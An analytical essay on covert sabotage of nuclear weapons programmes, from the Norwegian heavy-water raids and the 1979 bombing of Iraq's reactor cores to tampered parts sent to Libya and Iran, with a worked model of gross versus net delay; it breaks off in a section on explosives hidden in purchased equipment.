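# Covert sabotage of weapons and other dangerous technology programmes: how much it delays them and what reactions it provokes

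## What covert sabotage is and how a delay is measured

Covert sabotage of a weapons programme is secret action by one state to slow another state's work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or on the missiles that carry them. The saboteur damages the programme's equipment, supplies, computers or workforce, and hides or denies its involvement. The best-known cases concern nuclear programmes: the Allied operations against Germany's in the Second World War, Israel's reported operations against Iraq's in the 1970s, and the long campaign against Iran's, which included the computer worm Stuxnet. Such sabotage is a form of counterproliferation, which is action to stop or slow a state's acquisition of these weapons. A newer proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would apply the method to artificial intelligence. States would deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening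 to sabotage any project that attempted it.

People who defend sabotage usually argue that it delays the target programme. Testing that claim requires defining "delay" carefully, because an operation can destroy a hall full of machines without changing when the programme finishes.

### Sabotage, secrecy and subversion

*Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025) defines sabotage as the weaponization of friction to degrade a system's performance from within. Friction is the ordinary inefficiency of any organisation, such as broken parts, quarrels between colleagues and lost paperwork. Managers can normally cope with it, but a saboteur adds to it until they can't. In an American University interview, *Constructing a 'Theory of Sabotage'*, Rovner traces the idea partly to a guide that the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime forerunner of the CIA, wrote for saboteurs behind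 enemy lines. He was struck by how much the guide relies on slowly wearing down efficiency and morale, rather than on spectacular violence.

The words "from within" exclude an air raid on a uranium plant, because the bombers succeed by overwhelming the defenders. The definition does cover a bomb inside a machine part that the plant ordered, or malicious code in its control computers. Sabotage need not be violent. Rovner and colleagues count even assassination and propaganda as possible means, so long as the purpose is to make the target organisation work worse. This definition is broad enough to include a civil servant who obstructs a law he dislikes, but the breadth suits weapons programmes, since killing an engineer, supplying a faulty valve and spreading a rumour about faulty valves can all slow the same project.

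A clandestine operation is itself hidden, so the target does not know that it is under attack. In a covert operation, the target may see the effects, but the sponsor hides or denies its role. The operation that made pagers explode across Lebanon in September 2024 was first clandestine and then covert. It was clandestine while members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, carried the pagers without suspecting anything. It became covert when the explosions killed at least twelve people and injured thousands, because the attack was then obvious and only the sponsor's identity was in any doubt. That doubt was small even before Israel's prime minister gave Donald Trump a golden pager in February 2025.

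Most sabotage follows that course, with a clandestine intrusion and then a visible result, though a long time can pass between the two. If engineers blame repeated machine failures on a bad batch of parts, the operation stays clandestine even while it does damage. This matters a good deal for delay, because a target that does not suspect sabotage has no reason to guard against it.

Sabotage also differs from subversion, which manipulates people or institutions into producing something the subverter wants, whereas sabotage only takes capability away. Bribing a minister to cancel a missile project would be subversion, and spoiling the missile's fuel would be sabotage. Maschmeyer's earlier article on cyber operations, *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), instead treats sabotage as one of the effects that subversion can produce. It defines subversion as secretly exploiting weaknesses in a system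 to turn it against its owner. The difference in terms matters little, since both kinds of operation depend on getting inside unnoticed and so face the same limits.

### What secrecy costs the attacker

The oldest of those limits is a trade-off between secrecy and scale. An operation small enough to stay hidden will probably not achieve much. Changing the strategic situation takes more people, more access and more damage, each of which gives the target another chance to notice. Rovner and colleagues therefore conclude that sabotage has limited value alone and works best in support of something else, such as sanctions, negotiation or military force. In their wartime example, sabotage in occupied Europe did not defeat Germany, but there is some evidence that it helped to pin down German forces before the Normandy landings.

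Maschmeyer adds time and reliability to the bargain. An intruder has to find weaknesses in a system that somebody else designed, exploit them without detection, gain control of the relevant part and keep that control long enough to do damage. These efforts, he argues, limit three things:

- speed, the time from the start of an operation until it produces effects;
- intensity, which combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets suffer;
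- control, over the system and over what happens once the attacker interferes with it.

Maschmeyer's "trilemma" is that a gain in speed, intensity or control tends to cause losses in the other two, so an attacker can maximise two at most. An attacker in a hurry does less reconnaissance and makes more mistakes, which reduces control. One who wants more intense effects needs wider or deeper access, which raises the risk of discovery, and reducing that risk takes time. Stuxnet, which Maschmeyer regards as carefully calibrated, took about five years to develop.

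In a summary for Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, he explains why discovery is so damaging. Once victims discover an intrusion, they can stop it fairly simply by arresting the spy, revoking the stolen password or removing the malicious code. The intrusion must therefore stay hidden at least until the effect occurs, whether or not the attacker is identified afterwards.

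Maschmeyer tested the theory on five cyber operations against Ukraine that investigators attribute to Russian-sponsored hackers. He chose the case because the attackers had nearly every advantage, including years to practise and a close knowledge of Ukrainian institutions and equipment. An attack on the election commission's computers in 2014 took only three months, but it failed to affect the vote because the hackers had missed a security measure and the commission's systems were working again within 20 hours. An attack on the power grid in 2015 took 19 months and was much larger in scale, though the defenders discovered the intrusion early. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is limited to five operations by one state, and Maschmeyer assessed them himself.

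Healey (2022) objects that the argument's verdict of limited usefulness ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replies by granting that states can use cyber operations in many settings, but maintains that they work less well the more important and urgent the goal is. A later article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, accepts that the trade-off describes US Cyber Command but attributes much of the slowness to a force design inherited from the intelligence world. Under that design, operations that could help within hours take weeks or months. If so, some of the slowness is bureaucratic, and organising the force differently could reduce it.

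For counterproliferation, the loss of speed is probably the easiest to accept. A nuclear programme takes years, often decades, so an attacker has years to prepare. But the programme changes in the meantime, and the engineers may have replaced the equipment whose weakness the attacker has studied for three years.

### Two routes to a bomb

The damage sabotage does depends on what it hits. In a nuclear weapons programme, the most important target is the machinery for making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains an explosive chain reaction, because producing this material is usually the slowest part of building a first weapon.

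One route to a nuclear weapon uses enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the useful isotope; nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to a few per cent for the fuel of most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for weapons. Plants usually enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. Engineers convert the uranium into a gas and feed it into a tall, thin cylinder that spins extremely fast. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant connects many of them in cascades, with each stage passing slightly richer gas to the next.

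Centrifuges are vulnerable to sabotage in several ways because they are fragile and need specialised parts that a newcomer often has to buy abroad. But a plant has many centrifuges and can often keep running after losing some. Breaking centrifuges also doesn't remove the uranium a plant has already enriched, and well over half of the separation work needed for weapon-grade material is complete when uranium reaches reactor grade. Rovner and colleagues make this point about Iran, whose total production of enriched uranium rose during the Stuxnet attacks.

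The other route uses plutonium, which hardly occurs in nature and has to be made in a reactor. Uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns, through two radioactive decays, into plutonium-239. Workers then remove the spent fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. To sustain its chain reaction, such a reactor needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons to work as a moderator with natural uranium fuel. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, absorbs far fewer. A state with enough heavy water, or very pure graphite, can therefore run a reactor on natural uranium and skip enrichment. The plutonium route tends to depend on a few large items (a reactor, a stock of moderator and a reprocessing plant), and losing any one of them can halt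 production.

Outsiders learn about either route mostly through safeguards, the inspections, cameras and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check nuclear material. At a declared enrichment plant, inspectors can establish how much uranium went in, how much came out and how enriched it was, and roughly how many centrifuges the operator has installed. They see far less of the workshops that make centrifuge parts, and nothing of a secret plant until somebody finds it. Weapon design may involve no nuclear material for them to check. Outsiders therefore have figures for measuring a delay at a declared plant, but may have none for a delay in a workshop or design office.

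### Gross delay and net delay

Gross delay is the time the target needs to repair or replace what the saboteurs damaged. Net delay, the measure that matters, is how much later the programme reaches its goal than it would have without the sabotage, after all its adaptations. Nobody can observe net delay directly, because it involves a comparison with a history that did not happen.

Even a long repair may not delay a project's finish. A large project's critical path is the chain of tasks that determines the earliest date it can finish. Tasks off that path have slack, which is time they can lose before they hold up other work. Suppose saboteurs destroy a piece of test equipment that the designers will not need for another year, and a replacement takes six months. The gross delay is six months, but the net delay is zero. The attack has still used up half the slack, so a second setback of seven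 months to the same task would put the programme a month behind.

In a hypothetical programme with 24 months of work left, the six-month setback falls on the critical path. The sabotage stops all work for six months, and work then resumes at a pace that depends on how the leadership reacts.

| Pace after the setback | Time for the remaining work | Total, with the six-month stop | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
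| Unchanged | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| 25 per cent faster | 19.2 months | 25.2 months | 1.2 months |
| One third faster | 18 months | 24 months | None |
| 10 per cent slower | 26.7 months | 32.7 months | 8.7 months |

A programme that responds by working 25 per cent faster finishes its 24 months of work in 19.2 months (24/1.25), making up 4.8 of the six months it lost. Working one third faster makes up all six. In general, the net delay is *d* − *Ws*/(1 + *s*), where *d* is the setback, *W* the work remaining and *s* the proportional speed-up. The net delay is zero when *s* equals *d*/(*W* − *d*).

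The net delay depends heavily on how much work remains. With 12 months to go, the same 25 per cent acceleration recovers 2.4 months and leaves a net delay of 3.6 months. With 60 months to go, it recovers 12 months, and the programme finishes six months earlier than it would have without the attack. This calculation underlies the fear that an early attack may backfire. It assumes that the target can sustain the faster pace for years, which takes money and skilled people that a new programme may not have. It also assumes that the attack caused the acceleration. If the leadership had already decided to build a second plant, the extra speed belongs in the counterfactual because it would have happened without the attack.

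The last row of the table shows the opposite possibility, where the net delay exceeds the repair time. Rovner and colleagues stress that doubt about the source of a failure can matter as much as the failure. Officials may impose new security checks, hunt for traitors and stop trusting sound equipment, which slows the work long after the repairs are finished.

The length of a delay also depends on which goal it is measured against. A monograph from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, divides Iran's nuclear options into "buildup, breakout, or bomb". Buildup is the accumulation of fissile material, and breakout usually means a rush to turn a civilian stock into enough weapon-grade material for a bomb. A setback to one of these need not delay the others. States also do not always move as fast as their engineers could. The Institute for Science and International Security (2012),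 a research group in Washington, judged Iran unlikely to break out that year, largely because it remained deterred and had limited options for making enough weapon-grade uranium quickly. When leaders are holding back by choice, breaking more machines may lengthen the time a breakout would take without delaying anything they actually do. The extra warning can still be valuable to the other side.

### Three tests of success

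Delay is a means to an end. According to *The Covert War against Iran's Nuclear Program* (Maher, 2012), the campaign against Iran was meant to give diplomacy and sanctions more time, not to cripple the programme permanently. Maher concluded at the time that covert action had become counterproductive because it deepened the hostility that any compromise would have to overcome. In later work, he judged such campaigns by whether they caused meaningful delay and disruption, increased the attacker's diplomatic leverage, and helped compel the target's leaders to accept limits on the programme.

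An operation can pass one test and fail another. A year's delay is of little use to diplomats if the target refuses to talk during that year, and slight damage may still greatly affect a leader's confidence. The Belfer Center's *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?*, an analysis by the journalist David Sanger, describes covert actions that repeatedly set Iran back for short periods and also convinced Iranian elites that outsiders had penetrated the programme's secrecy. If so, the sabotage may have contributed more to leverage than to delay. But Sanger also mentions economic pressure and the fear of an Israeli strike. These causes all operated in the same years, so anyone applying the leverage or compulsion tests has to separate their effects.

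Secrecy hinders compulsion more directly. To give in, a leader has to know roughly who is causing the damage and what concession would end it, and a well-hidden operation reveals neither. Rovner and colleagues add that operations small enough to remain deniable seldom do enough harm to coerce anyone. Attackers sometimes get round this by letting their role show while refusing to confirm it, but this gives the target somebody to retaliate against.

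Secrecy also undermines the delay test, although that test looks more technical. Measuring a delay requires knowing the target's true schedule and which of its failures were attacks. The attackers seldom know the schedule, the target's managers may not know which failures were attacks, and outsiders normally know neither.

Centrifuges also break and fuel explodes by accident, especially in a young programme that buys its parts where it can. Investigators can mistake accidents for sabotage and sabotage for accidents. After a train derailment in India killed 151 people in 2016, the railway minister alluded to sabotage, but forensic reports later ruled out explosives as the cause of the fractured track. Officials can also overestimate the scale of real sabotage. When a lone petty criminal attacked British naval dockyards during the American War of Independence, alarmed officers were convinced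 that they faced a much larger and better-directed gang. A count of "sabotage incidents" at a nuclear site may well include some accidents and miss some real sabotage.

Finally, nearly everyone who offers an estimate of the delay has a stake in it. Officials on the attacking side have reason to exaggerate it, and they usually speak to journalists anonymously. Officials on the receiving side may play down the damage to protect morale, or blame foreign agents for their own failures. Some victims prefer to keep quiet. Rovner and colleagues point out that silence lets a government rebuild its defences, study the intruder's methods and avoid public pressure to retaliate. An operation that nobody mentions may therefore have caused a long delay or none.

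## Destroying scarce materials and parts

The most direct way to delay a programme is to destroy something it needs and can't quickly replace. A new nuclear programme offers many such targets because it often has only one plant, one shipment or one supplier for an essential item. Rovner and colleagues point out that aspiring nuclear states rely on networks of foreign suppliers, some of whom don't know what they are supplying, and that saboteurs can attack bottlenecks in these networks. They add that such attacks seldom end a programme because a committed state can replace parts and find other suppliers.

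After an attack, the target can repair the damaged item, build another, buy one elsewhere or change the design so that it no longer needs one. The gross delay is the time the quickest feasible option takes. If an attack stops a plant for *T* years and destroys a stock *S* of material that the plant makes at a rate of *p* per year, the setback is *T* + *S*/*p* years, because the plant must also replace the stock. Losing the same amount of material therefore delays a slow producer longer than a fast one.

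The best-known attacks of this kind are the Allied operations against Norwegian heavy water between 1942 and 1944, and the 1979 bombing of reactor cores that a French firm had built for Iraq.

### Why Germany had one source of heavy water

Only about 0.015 per cent of the hydrogen in ordinary water is deuterium. Electrolysis, which splits water with an electric current, releases ordinary hydrogen more readily than deuterium, so the remaining water becomes slightly richer in deuterium. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water* (Waltham, 1998), producing one litre enriched to 10 per cent requires electrolysing 2,700 litres of water with 320 megawatt-hours of electricity, and the process must be repeated many times to reach purity. Heavy water was therefore affordable mainly as a by-product. The Norwegian company Norsk Hydro was already electrolysing water on a huge scale to make fertiliser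 at Vemork, a hydroelectric site near Rjukan. By 1935 it was selling nearly pure heavy water at a tenth of the American price.

In March 1940 a French intelligence officer persuaded Norsk Hydro to hand over its whole stock of heavy water, 185 kg, and took it out of the country. Germany invaded Norway the next month and captured the plant, but the stock was gone. The chemical company I. G. Farben took control and raised output from 20 litres a year to about one ton. The stock the French had removed was equal to more than eight years' production at the old rate, but only about ten weeks' at the new one.

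German physicists estimated that a reactor would need four to five tons of heavy water. Paul Harteck, a chemist on the project, helped develop a process that would raise Vemork's output to about that much a year, and in 1941 the occupiers made the Norwegians install it at their own expense. At the end of that year Harteck and a colleague also proposed a second plant, in Germany. Army Ordnance, the military office that paid for the research, preferred to rely on Norway because it was cheaper.

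Very pure graphite could have done the same job in a reactor, and historians disagree about why Germany gave it up. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, a survey of about 90 early reactor experiments, blames a measurement that the physicist Walther Bothe made in January 1941. Bothe calculated that neutrons travel about 35 cm in graphite before capture, when the correct figure is about 50 cm, perhaps because his sample was impure. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) rejects this explanation and argues that the Germans chose to abandon graphite after weighing material shortages and wartime priorities. Waltham's account fits the second view better, since he writes that the researchers recognised the probable impurities and worked out how to remove them, but Army Ordnance refused to pay for trials.

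If Waltham is right, Germany depended on Vemork partly because the project had low priority. The army could have paid for purer graphite or a second heavy-water plant, but it paid for neither. This makes it harder to estimate what the saboteurs achieved, because a government that wouldn't pay for a second source may not have been pursuing the project urgently.

### The attacks in Norway

The Allies attacked four times in fifteen months, with very different results.

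| Operation | Heavy water lost | Production lost | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider raid, 19 November 1942 | None | None | 41 British and other Allied servicemen |
| Vemork raid, 27–28 February 1943 | About 500 kg | About two months, possibly more | None |
| American bombing, 16 November 1943 | Little or none | All later production, because Germany gave up the plant | A considerable number of Norwegian civilians |
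| Ferry sinking, 20 February 1944 | Up to 500 kg, mostly very dilute | None, because production had already ended | 18, including 14 Norwegian crew and passengers |

The first attempt failed before the soldiers reached the plant. Four Norwegians trained by the Special Operations Executive, Britain's wartime sabotage organisation, parachuted onto the plateau above Vemork in October 1942 to prepare for a larger force. A month later two bombers took off from Scotland, each towing a glider full of British soldiers. One bomber flew into a mountain, and both gliders crashed far from the landing site. The Germans captured, tortured and executed the survivors under Hitler's order to kill captured commandos. The raid also revealed the British target, and the Germans added mines, floodlights and guards at the plant.

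The four Norwegians survived the winter in hiding, and in February 1943 six more parachuted in to join them. Leif Tronstad and Jomar Brun, who had first proposed making heavy water at Vemork, helped to guide the operation, so the saboteurs knew the plant well. They crossed the ravine below it, entered the basement and blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water. They needed secrecy only until the charges exploded. To protect the people of Rjukan, they left a sub-machine gun behind so that the Germans would blame British forces. All of the saboteurs escaped, and Waltham records no injuries or reprisals.

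The Germans repaired the plant by April, although full production may have taken longer to return. At a ton a year, replacing the lost 500 kg would take another six months. The gross delay was therefore around eight months, mostly from the loss of the stock. If the planned expansion had already been running, the plant could have replaced the loss in five or six weeks.

German security was now much tighter, and the Special Operations Executive judged that a second commando raid would be extremely difficult. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, was impatient with British control of operations in Norway and pressed for a heavy air attack. In November 1943, 143 American bombers dropped 711 bombs, of which at least 600 missed the plant. The bombing killed many civilians and barely damaged the building that housed the heavy-water cells.

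The air raid, though not sabotage in the sense used here, ended production that the commandos had only interrupted. The Germans decided to move the heavy water and its production to Germany because, according to Waltham, they feared above all that more raids would endanger the explosives that Vemork also made.

To reach Germany, the remaining stock had to cross Lake Tinn on a railway ferry. Knut Haukelid, one of the February saboteurs, had stayed in the area, and he and local helpers hid a bomb on the ferry. It sank in deep water with ordinary passengers aboard. According to the shipping records, the barrels held about 500 kg of heavy water in total, but the contents of most barrels were only 0.5 to 1 per cent heavy water. The Germans would have had to concentrate it again before using it in a reactor. They may have salvaged a few half-full barrels that floated. The sinking killed 14 Norwegians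 and deprived Germany of much less usable material than the February raid, which killed nobody.

### Did the attacks deny Germany a reactor?

Reed's figures support a fairly strong case that they did. In 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist on the German project, and his colleague Robert Döpel got the first clear sign that a pile (an early reactor) of uranium and heavy water was multiplying neutrons. They predicted that about five tons of heavy water and ten tons of uranium metal would produce a self-sustaining reaction. The later German piles never contained more than about 1.5 tons of heavy water. Heisenberg's group assembled the last one in a cellar at Haigerloch in early 1945, with 664 uranium cubes hanging in about 1.5 tons of heavy water. It came close enough to a self-sustaining reaction for the scientists to estimate that a pile 50 per cent larger would work.

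On that estimate, they were short of only about 750 kg of heavy water. The February raid had destroyed two thirds of that amount, and further production at Vemork could have supplied the rest. Waltham agrees that the lack of new supplies caused the experimenters severe difficulties.

The case is weaker if Germany really needed the full five tons. At a ton a year, an undisturbed Vemork would have taken another three and a half years to make up the difference. Only the planned expansion could have closed the gap in time, and the Norwegians were still building the new equipment at the end of 1942. It is hard to know whether the expanded plant would have reached its target under occupation.

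The estimate at Haigerloch may also have been too optimistic. Reed describes a 2009 computer analysis in which Italian engineers found that each generation of neutrons in the pile would have been only about 85 per cent as large as the one before. They traced the problem to the gaps between the cubes, which were only 5 to 8 cm wide, whereas neutrons need to pass through about 11 cm of heavy water to slow down sufficiently. Spreading the cubes out while keeping all 664 would have required a larger tank and more heavy water, so scarcity and poor design may have made each other worse.

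The project also had many problems that sabotage did not cause. Kurt Diebner, who led a separate army group, had found that uranium cubes worked better than the layers Heisenberg favoured, yet Heisenberg's group built two more large layered piles before adopting cubes. In June 1942 a hydrogen explosion in Leipzig destroyed a pile containing 140 kg of heavy water. Bombing drove the laboratories out of Berlin, and disputes with I. G. Farben over prices and patents stalled the effort to build a heavy-water plant in Germany. Waltham thinks the most important reason for the project's failure may have been its small size, since it never employed more than 70 scientists.

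The attacks probably delayed a German reactor, perhaps by a year or more, and may have prevented one from running before the surrender in May 1945. But the project might well have failed by then anyway.

### The delay to a bomb

The case that the attacks delayed a weapon is much weaker, mainly because Germany had limited its support for the research before the attacks began. On 5 December 1941 Erich Schumann, who oversaw the research for the army, told the institutes involved that the work could be justified only if it was certain to have a use in the foreseeable future. Later that month the army decided to cut its funding sharply and give up control of the research. In June 1942 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the munitions minister, that Germany couldn't produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some construction, including a bunker for a large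 pile, but no industrial bomb programme. The first glider left Scotland five months later.

Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, also concludes that the Nazi government gave up on building an atomic bomb in 1942. Heisenberg had judged that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years and an industrial effort that Germany couldn't make during the war. Gottstein is sympathetic to Heisenberg and accepts that he was relieved to escape a moral choice. Reed is more sceptical and suggests that German scientists later exaggerated both their knowledge and their scruples. This disagreement about motives doesn't affect the dates of the army's and Speer's decisions.

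A reactor would also have been only one step towards a plutonium bomb. The United States achieved its first chain reaction on 2 December 1942 and began shipping plutonium from its production reactors 26 months later, in February 1945, in a programme that cost nearly $2 billion. If Germany had started a reactor in the spring of 1944, when its new Berlin laboratory was ready, and matched the American pace, it would have produced its first substantial plutonium in the summer of 1946, more than a year after it surrendered. Germany would have been slower than this, because its scientists had apparently done little work on extracting plutonium from spent fuel.

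The operations probably delayed a German weapon little or not at all, even if they delayed a reactor for a long time. A working reactor might have persuaded Speer to revive the bomb programme, and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had already begun to explore plutonium's use as an explosive. But by 1944 even a complete change of policy would have come too late to matter in the war.

The Allies couldn't have done this calculation at the time. French intelligence had learned early in the war that Germany wanted large, regular supplies of heavy water. By 1941 scientists working in Cambridge had calculated that three to six tons would sustain a chain reaction, so they knew what such supplies might be for. The British also had an agent inside Vemork. But the Allies seem to have lacked reliable information about decisions in Berlin. Groves set up a large intelligence effort in 1943, but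 his investigators did not capture von Weizsäcker's papers in Strasbourg until late November 1944, nine months after the ferry was sunk. The papers identified the head of the German project and the addresses of its main institutes.

Given what the planners knew, the February raid was a sensible precaution, since a German bomb would have been catastrophic and the saboteurs could attack a single building. The bombing, which killed civilians and missed the target, is harder to defend. So is the sinking of a passenger ferry to destroy a cargo of mostly weak solution, though the planners may not have known how weak it was. Whether or not they were justified, these operations are not a good guide to what sabotage usually achieves. Rovner and colleagues complain that dramatic wartime stories, of which this one is the most famous, make it seem that a few daring people can change the course of a war.

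### Iraq's reactor cores at La Seyne-sur-Mer

Iraq depended on France alone for its reactor. In 1975 it agreed to buy a copy of Osiris, a French research reactor. According to Israel Defense's *Operation Opera*, Iraq had no alternative to that design. The French called the reactor Osirak, while Iraq named it Tammuz 1 and its smaller companion Tammuz 2. Israel feared that Iraq would use the project to make a weapon, either by diverting the highly enriched fuel or by making plutonium. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* reports that in 1978 France refused Israel's request to supply a less enriched fuel, "caramel", which would have been of little use in a bomb.

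At about three in the morning on 6 April 1979, explosives went off in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, where the equipment was stored. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *No Clue as to Identity of Saboteurs of French Nuclear Plant* reported that the equipment was due to leave by ship within 48 hours. The intruders had apparently used ordinary keys and disabled the alarms, and the police suspected someone inside the firm had helped them.

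Accounts of the damage vary. TIME's *Atom Thriller* described five charges and two ruined reactor cores. *'Foreign agents' blew up N-gear* (1979), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, cited the town's mayor, who said seven bombs had wrecked a dome-shaped protective shell for a core and damaged two experimental reactors. The mayor used to work in the shipyard and got his information from former colleagues. He also said that none of the equipment contained radioactive material. The attack therefore damaged manufactured parts, and Iraq lost none of its enriched fuel.

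Estimates of the delay range from six months to two years. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency wrote soon after the attack that the equipment would take two years to rebuild, and TIME's *Attack*, from June 1981, also reported a two-year delay in delivery. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the setback at six months, which is more convincing. The manufacturer repaired the cores instead of building new ones, which would explain why an early estimate for rebuilding was too long. The shorter delay also fits the state of the reactor when Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, because it was nearly ready to start. If the cores had arrived only that April, as a two-year delay implies, Iraq would have had about two months to install them and prepare the reactor.

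France's response helped to keep the delay short. The authorities imposed a news blackout and assigned their main intelligence services to investigate, but officials would not accuse any country. Several ecological groups claimed responsibility, but the police did not take them seriously. French newspapers hinted that Israel was responsible by recalling how its agents had sailed five embargoed gunboats out of Cherbourg in 1969. Shafaq News' *Seeking to thwart Iraq's nuclear program Israel bombed French warehouse, book claims* reports a later, much more detailed allegation that Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, carried out the bombing after recruiting some of the Iraqi engineers who visited France.

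Two French magazines suggested that their government was privately relieved, because the explosion gave it a reason not to send Iraq weapons-usable uranium. France was already developing a lower-grade fuel. If the magazines were right, France could have used the attack as an excuse to renegotiate or withdraw, which could have delayed Iraq far longer than the explosives did. But France went ahead with the repairs and delivered the reactor.

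### Replacement and the critical path

In both cases the machinery was easier to replace than the saboteurs might have hoped. The Germans had Vemork's cells working again within months, and the French firm still had the designs and skilled workers it needed to repair the cores. The lost heavy water was harder for Germany to replace. No other producer within its reach could sell it 500 kg, so it had to wait for Vemork to make more. Iraq lost no comparable stock. It couldn't have built the cores itself, and relying on one supplier had exposed it to the attack, but that supplier could repair them as long as France was willing to honour the contract.

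The cores were probably on the critical path to a working reactor, since Iraq couldn't start one without them. But the reactor's start would have slipped by the full six months only if the site near Baghdad had been ready to receive them. A plutonium weapon would have taken longer, since Iraq would also have had to produce the plutonium and separate it in a plant that Italy had agreed to supply. Delays in any of that work could have reduced or eliminated the effect of the time lost in France.

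A German reactor also depended on heavy water, and for longer, because the project had given up graphite and had no second heavy-water plant. Losing heavy water could hardly delay a bomb that Germany had already decided not to build during the war. Iraq's leaders, by contrast, continued their programme after the air strike of 1981. Enrichment did not require a French reactor, and they turned to a more secret enrichment programme, according to the American Duelfer Report (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

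## Supplying faulty parts and false designs

Saboteurs who tamper with goods instead of destroying them can leave the buyer unaware for months, whereas Germany and Iraq knew at once what they had lost at Vemork and La Seyne-sur-Mer. The buyer pays for the part, takes it past its own guards, installs it and may connect other equipment to it before anything goes wrong. A false design also wastes engineers' time, because they may have to build it before they learn that it doesn't work.

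Tampering also exposes the saboteurs to less danger. Rovner and colleagues point out that long supply chains let saboteurs compromise a machine on neutral or friendly territory, somewhere between the factory and the site, so nobody has to enter the target country.

### Why secret buyers are easy to cheat

A nuclear programme that is under sanctions, or that wants to stay hidden, often has to buy parts such as vacuum pumps through trading companies that disguise where the parts are going. An intelligence service can bribe, threaten or impersonate any of these dealers. A company buying openly can order a pump from the manufacturer, send an engineer to inspect it and return it if it fails, but the programme loses most of these protections. It can hardly complain to the manufacturer about a faulty pump without revealing that it has one, and it may not know another dealer willing to take the risk.

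Mohammad Javad Zarif, then an Iranian vice president, made this argument in January 2025. According to ABC News' *Israel supplied Iran with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, top official acknowledges*, he said sanctions force Iran to buy through several dealers instead of directly from a factory, and that if Israel infiltrates one dealer it can "install anything". Zarif had a political reason to stress the harm sanctions do, since he had helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal that lifted many of them, but the weakness he described doesn't depend on his motives.

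Testing catches only some sabotaged parts. Engineers can detect a pump that never worked by switching it on before they install it, but they are less likely to catch a fault that appears after months of running, or explosives sealed inside a solid block. Taking a part to pieces may ruin it, and the buyer may lack the drawings needed to recognise an alteration.

Avoiding one kind of attack can also make another easier. Hezbollah adopted pagers because it feared hacking and electronic spying. Rovner and colleagues explain that few companies still made such old technology, and that the shortage of suppliers gave Israel its opportunity.

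### The Khan network and the doctored pumps

The most important middlemen for Libya and Iran belonged to the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's bomb programme who sold nuclear technology abroad. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who specialised in vacuum equipment, had worked with Khan since the 1970s, and his sons Urs and Marco later joined him. The family also worked for the CIA. *In Nuclear Net's Undoing, a Web of Shadowy Deals* (Broad and Sanger, 2009) cites officials who said the agency paid the Tinners as much as $10 million over four years. In return, they supplied information that helped expose the network and end Libya's bomb programme.

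American and European officials also told Broad and Sanger that the Tinners helped send sabotaged equipment to Libya and Iran. In 2003 and 2004, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found identical vacuum pumps in the two countries. Centrifuges need a good vacuum because air would slow and heat the spinning cylinders. The pumps looked sound, but somebody had damaged them so that they wouldn't work properly. The inspectors traced them from Pfeiffer Vacuum, a German manufacturer, to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. A European official said experts there had disabled them.

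The evidence of tampering is fairly strong, because inspectors found the same fault in two countries and could trace the pumps back to the United States, but the evidence that the Tinners delivered them is weak. The Institute for Science and International Security wrote in *Eli Lake's New Report and the Inadvertent Conflation of Sources* that it did not know whether the family was involved. It warned that the Tinners had often encouraged exaggerated accounts of their work for the CIA, hoping to avoid prosecution.

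The dates are also uncertain. American officials said that the CIA recruited Urs Tinner in 2000. But Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, report that Friedrich's testimony at the family's 2012 trial made it appear that the collaboration began only in 2003, the year of a $1 million contract with a CIA front company. If so, the family would have had little time to help with pumps that inspectors began to find the same year.

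The pumps probably caused little delay, whoever delivered them. According to ISIS, the German magazine Focus reported that the manufacturer had sold only seven of them to American national laboratories, in 2000. A senior official close to the inspectors said that just one reached Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, through a trading company in Dubai. A plant can replace one pump, though Iran may have spent some time working out why this one didn't run.

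### The power supply at Natanz

A faulty power supply did more damage. The motors that spin centrifuges need a steady, high-frequency current, and one supply can feed many machines, so a fault can affect them all. Broad and Sanger report that Iran received the faulty supply from Turkey, where Khan's network dealt with two makers of industrial control equipment, and installed it at Natanz. It failed in early 2006, and 50 centrifuges exploded.

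Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, later said that investigators had found signs of manipulation and that after the failure "we checked all the imported instruments". His diagnosis is uncertain, because Iran was still learning to run centrifuges and may have caused the failure itself. But it fits the broader effort that American officials described to Broad and Sanger. Sabotage seems more likely than not, though nobody has publicly shown who altered the unit or at what point on its journey.

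Broad and Sanger call the failure a serious but temporary setback. They don't estimate the delay, and the number of broken machines isn't enough to work it out. An American intelligence official said only that crippling such equipment would "buy us some time and space".

### Explosives in purchased equipment

Zarif also said that Iran's atomic energy organisation had bought a centrifuge platform in which Israel had hidden explosives. ABC News connects his remark with a blast that wrecked an underground enrichment hall at Natanz in April 2021. A few months later, an Israeli television programme interviewed Yossi Cohen, the outgoing head of Mossad. The programme reported that a saboteur had supplied the centrifuges' marble base with an enormous quantity of explosives inside. Cohen all but acknowledged that Mossad was responsible.

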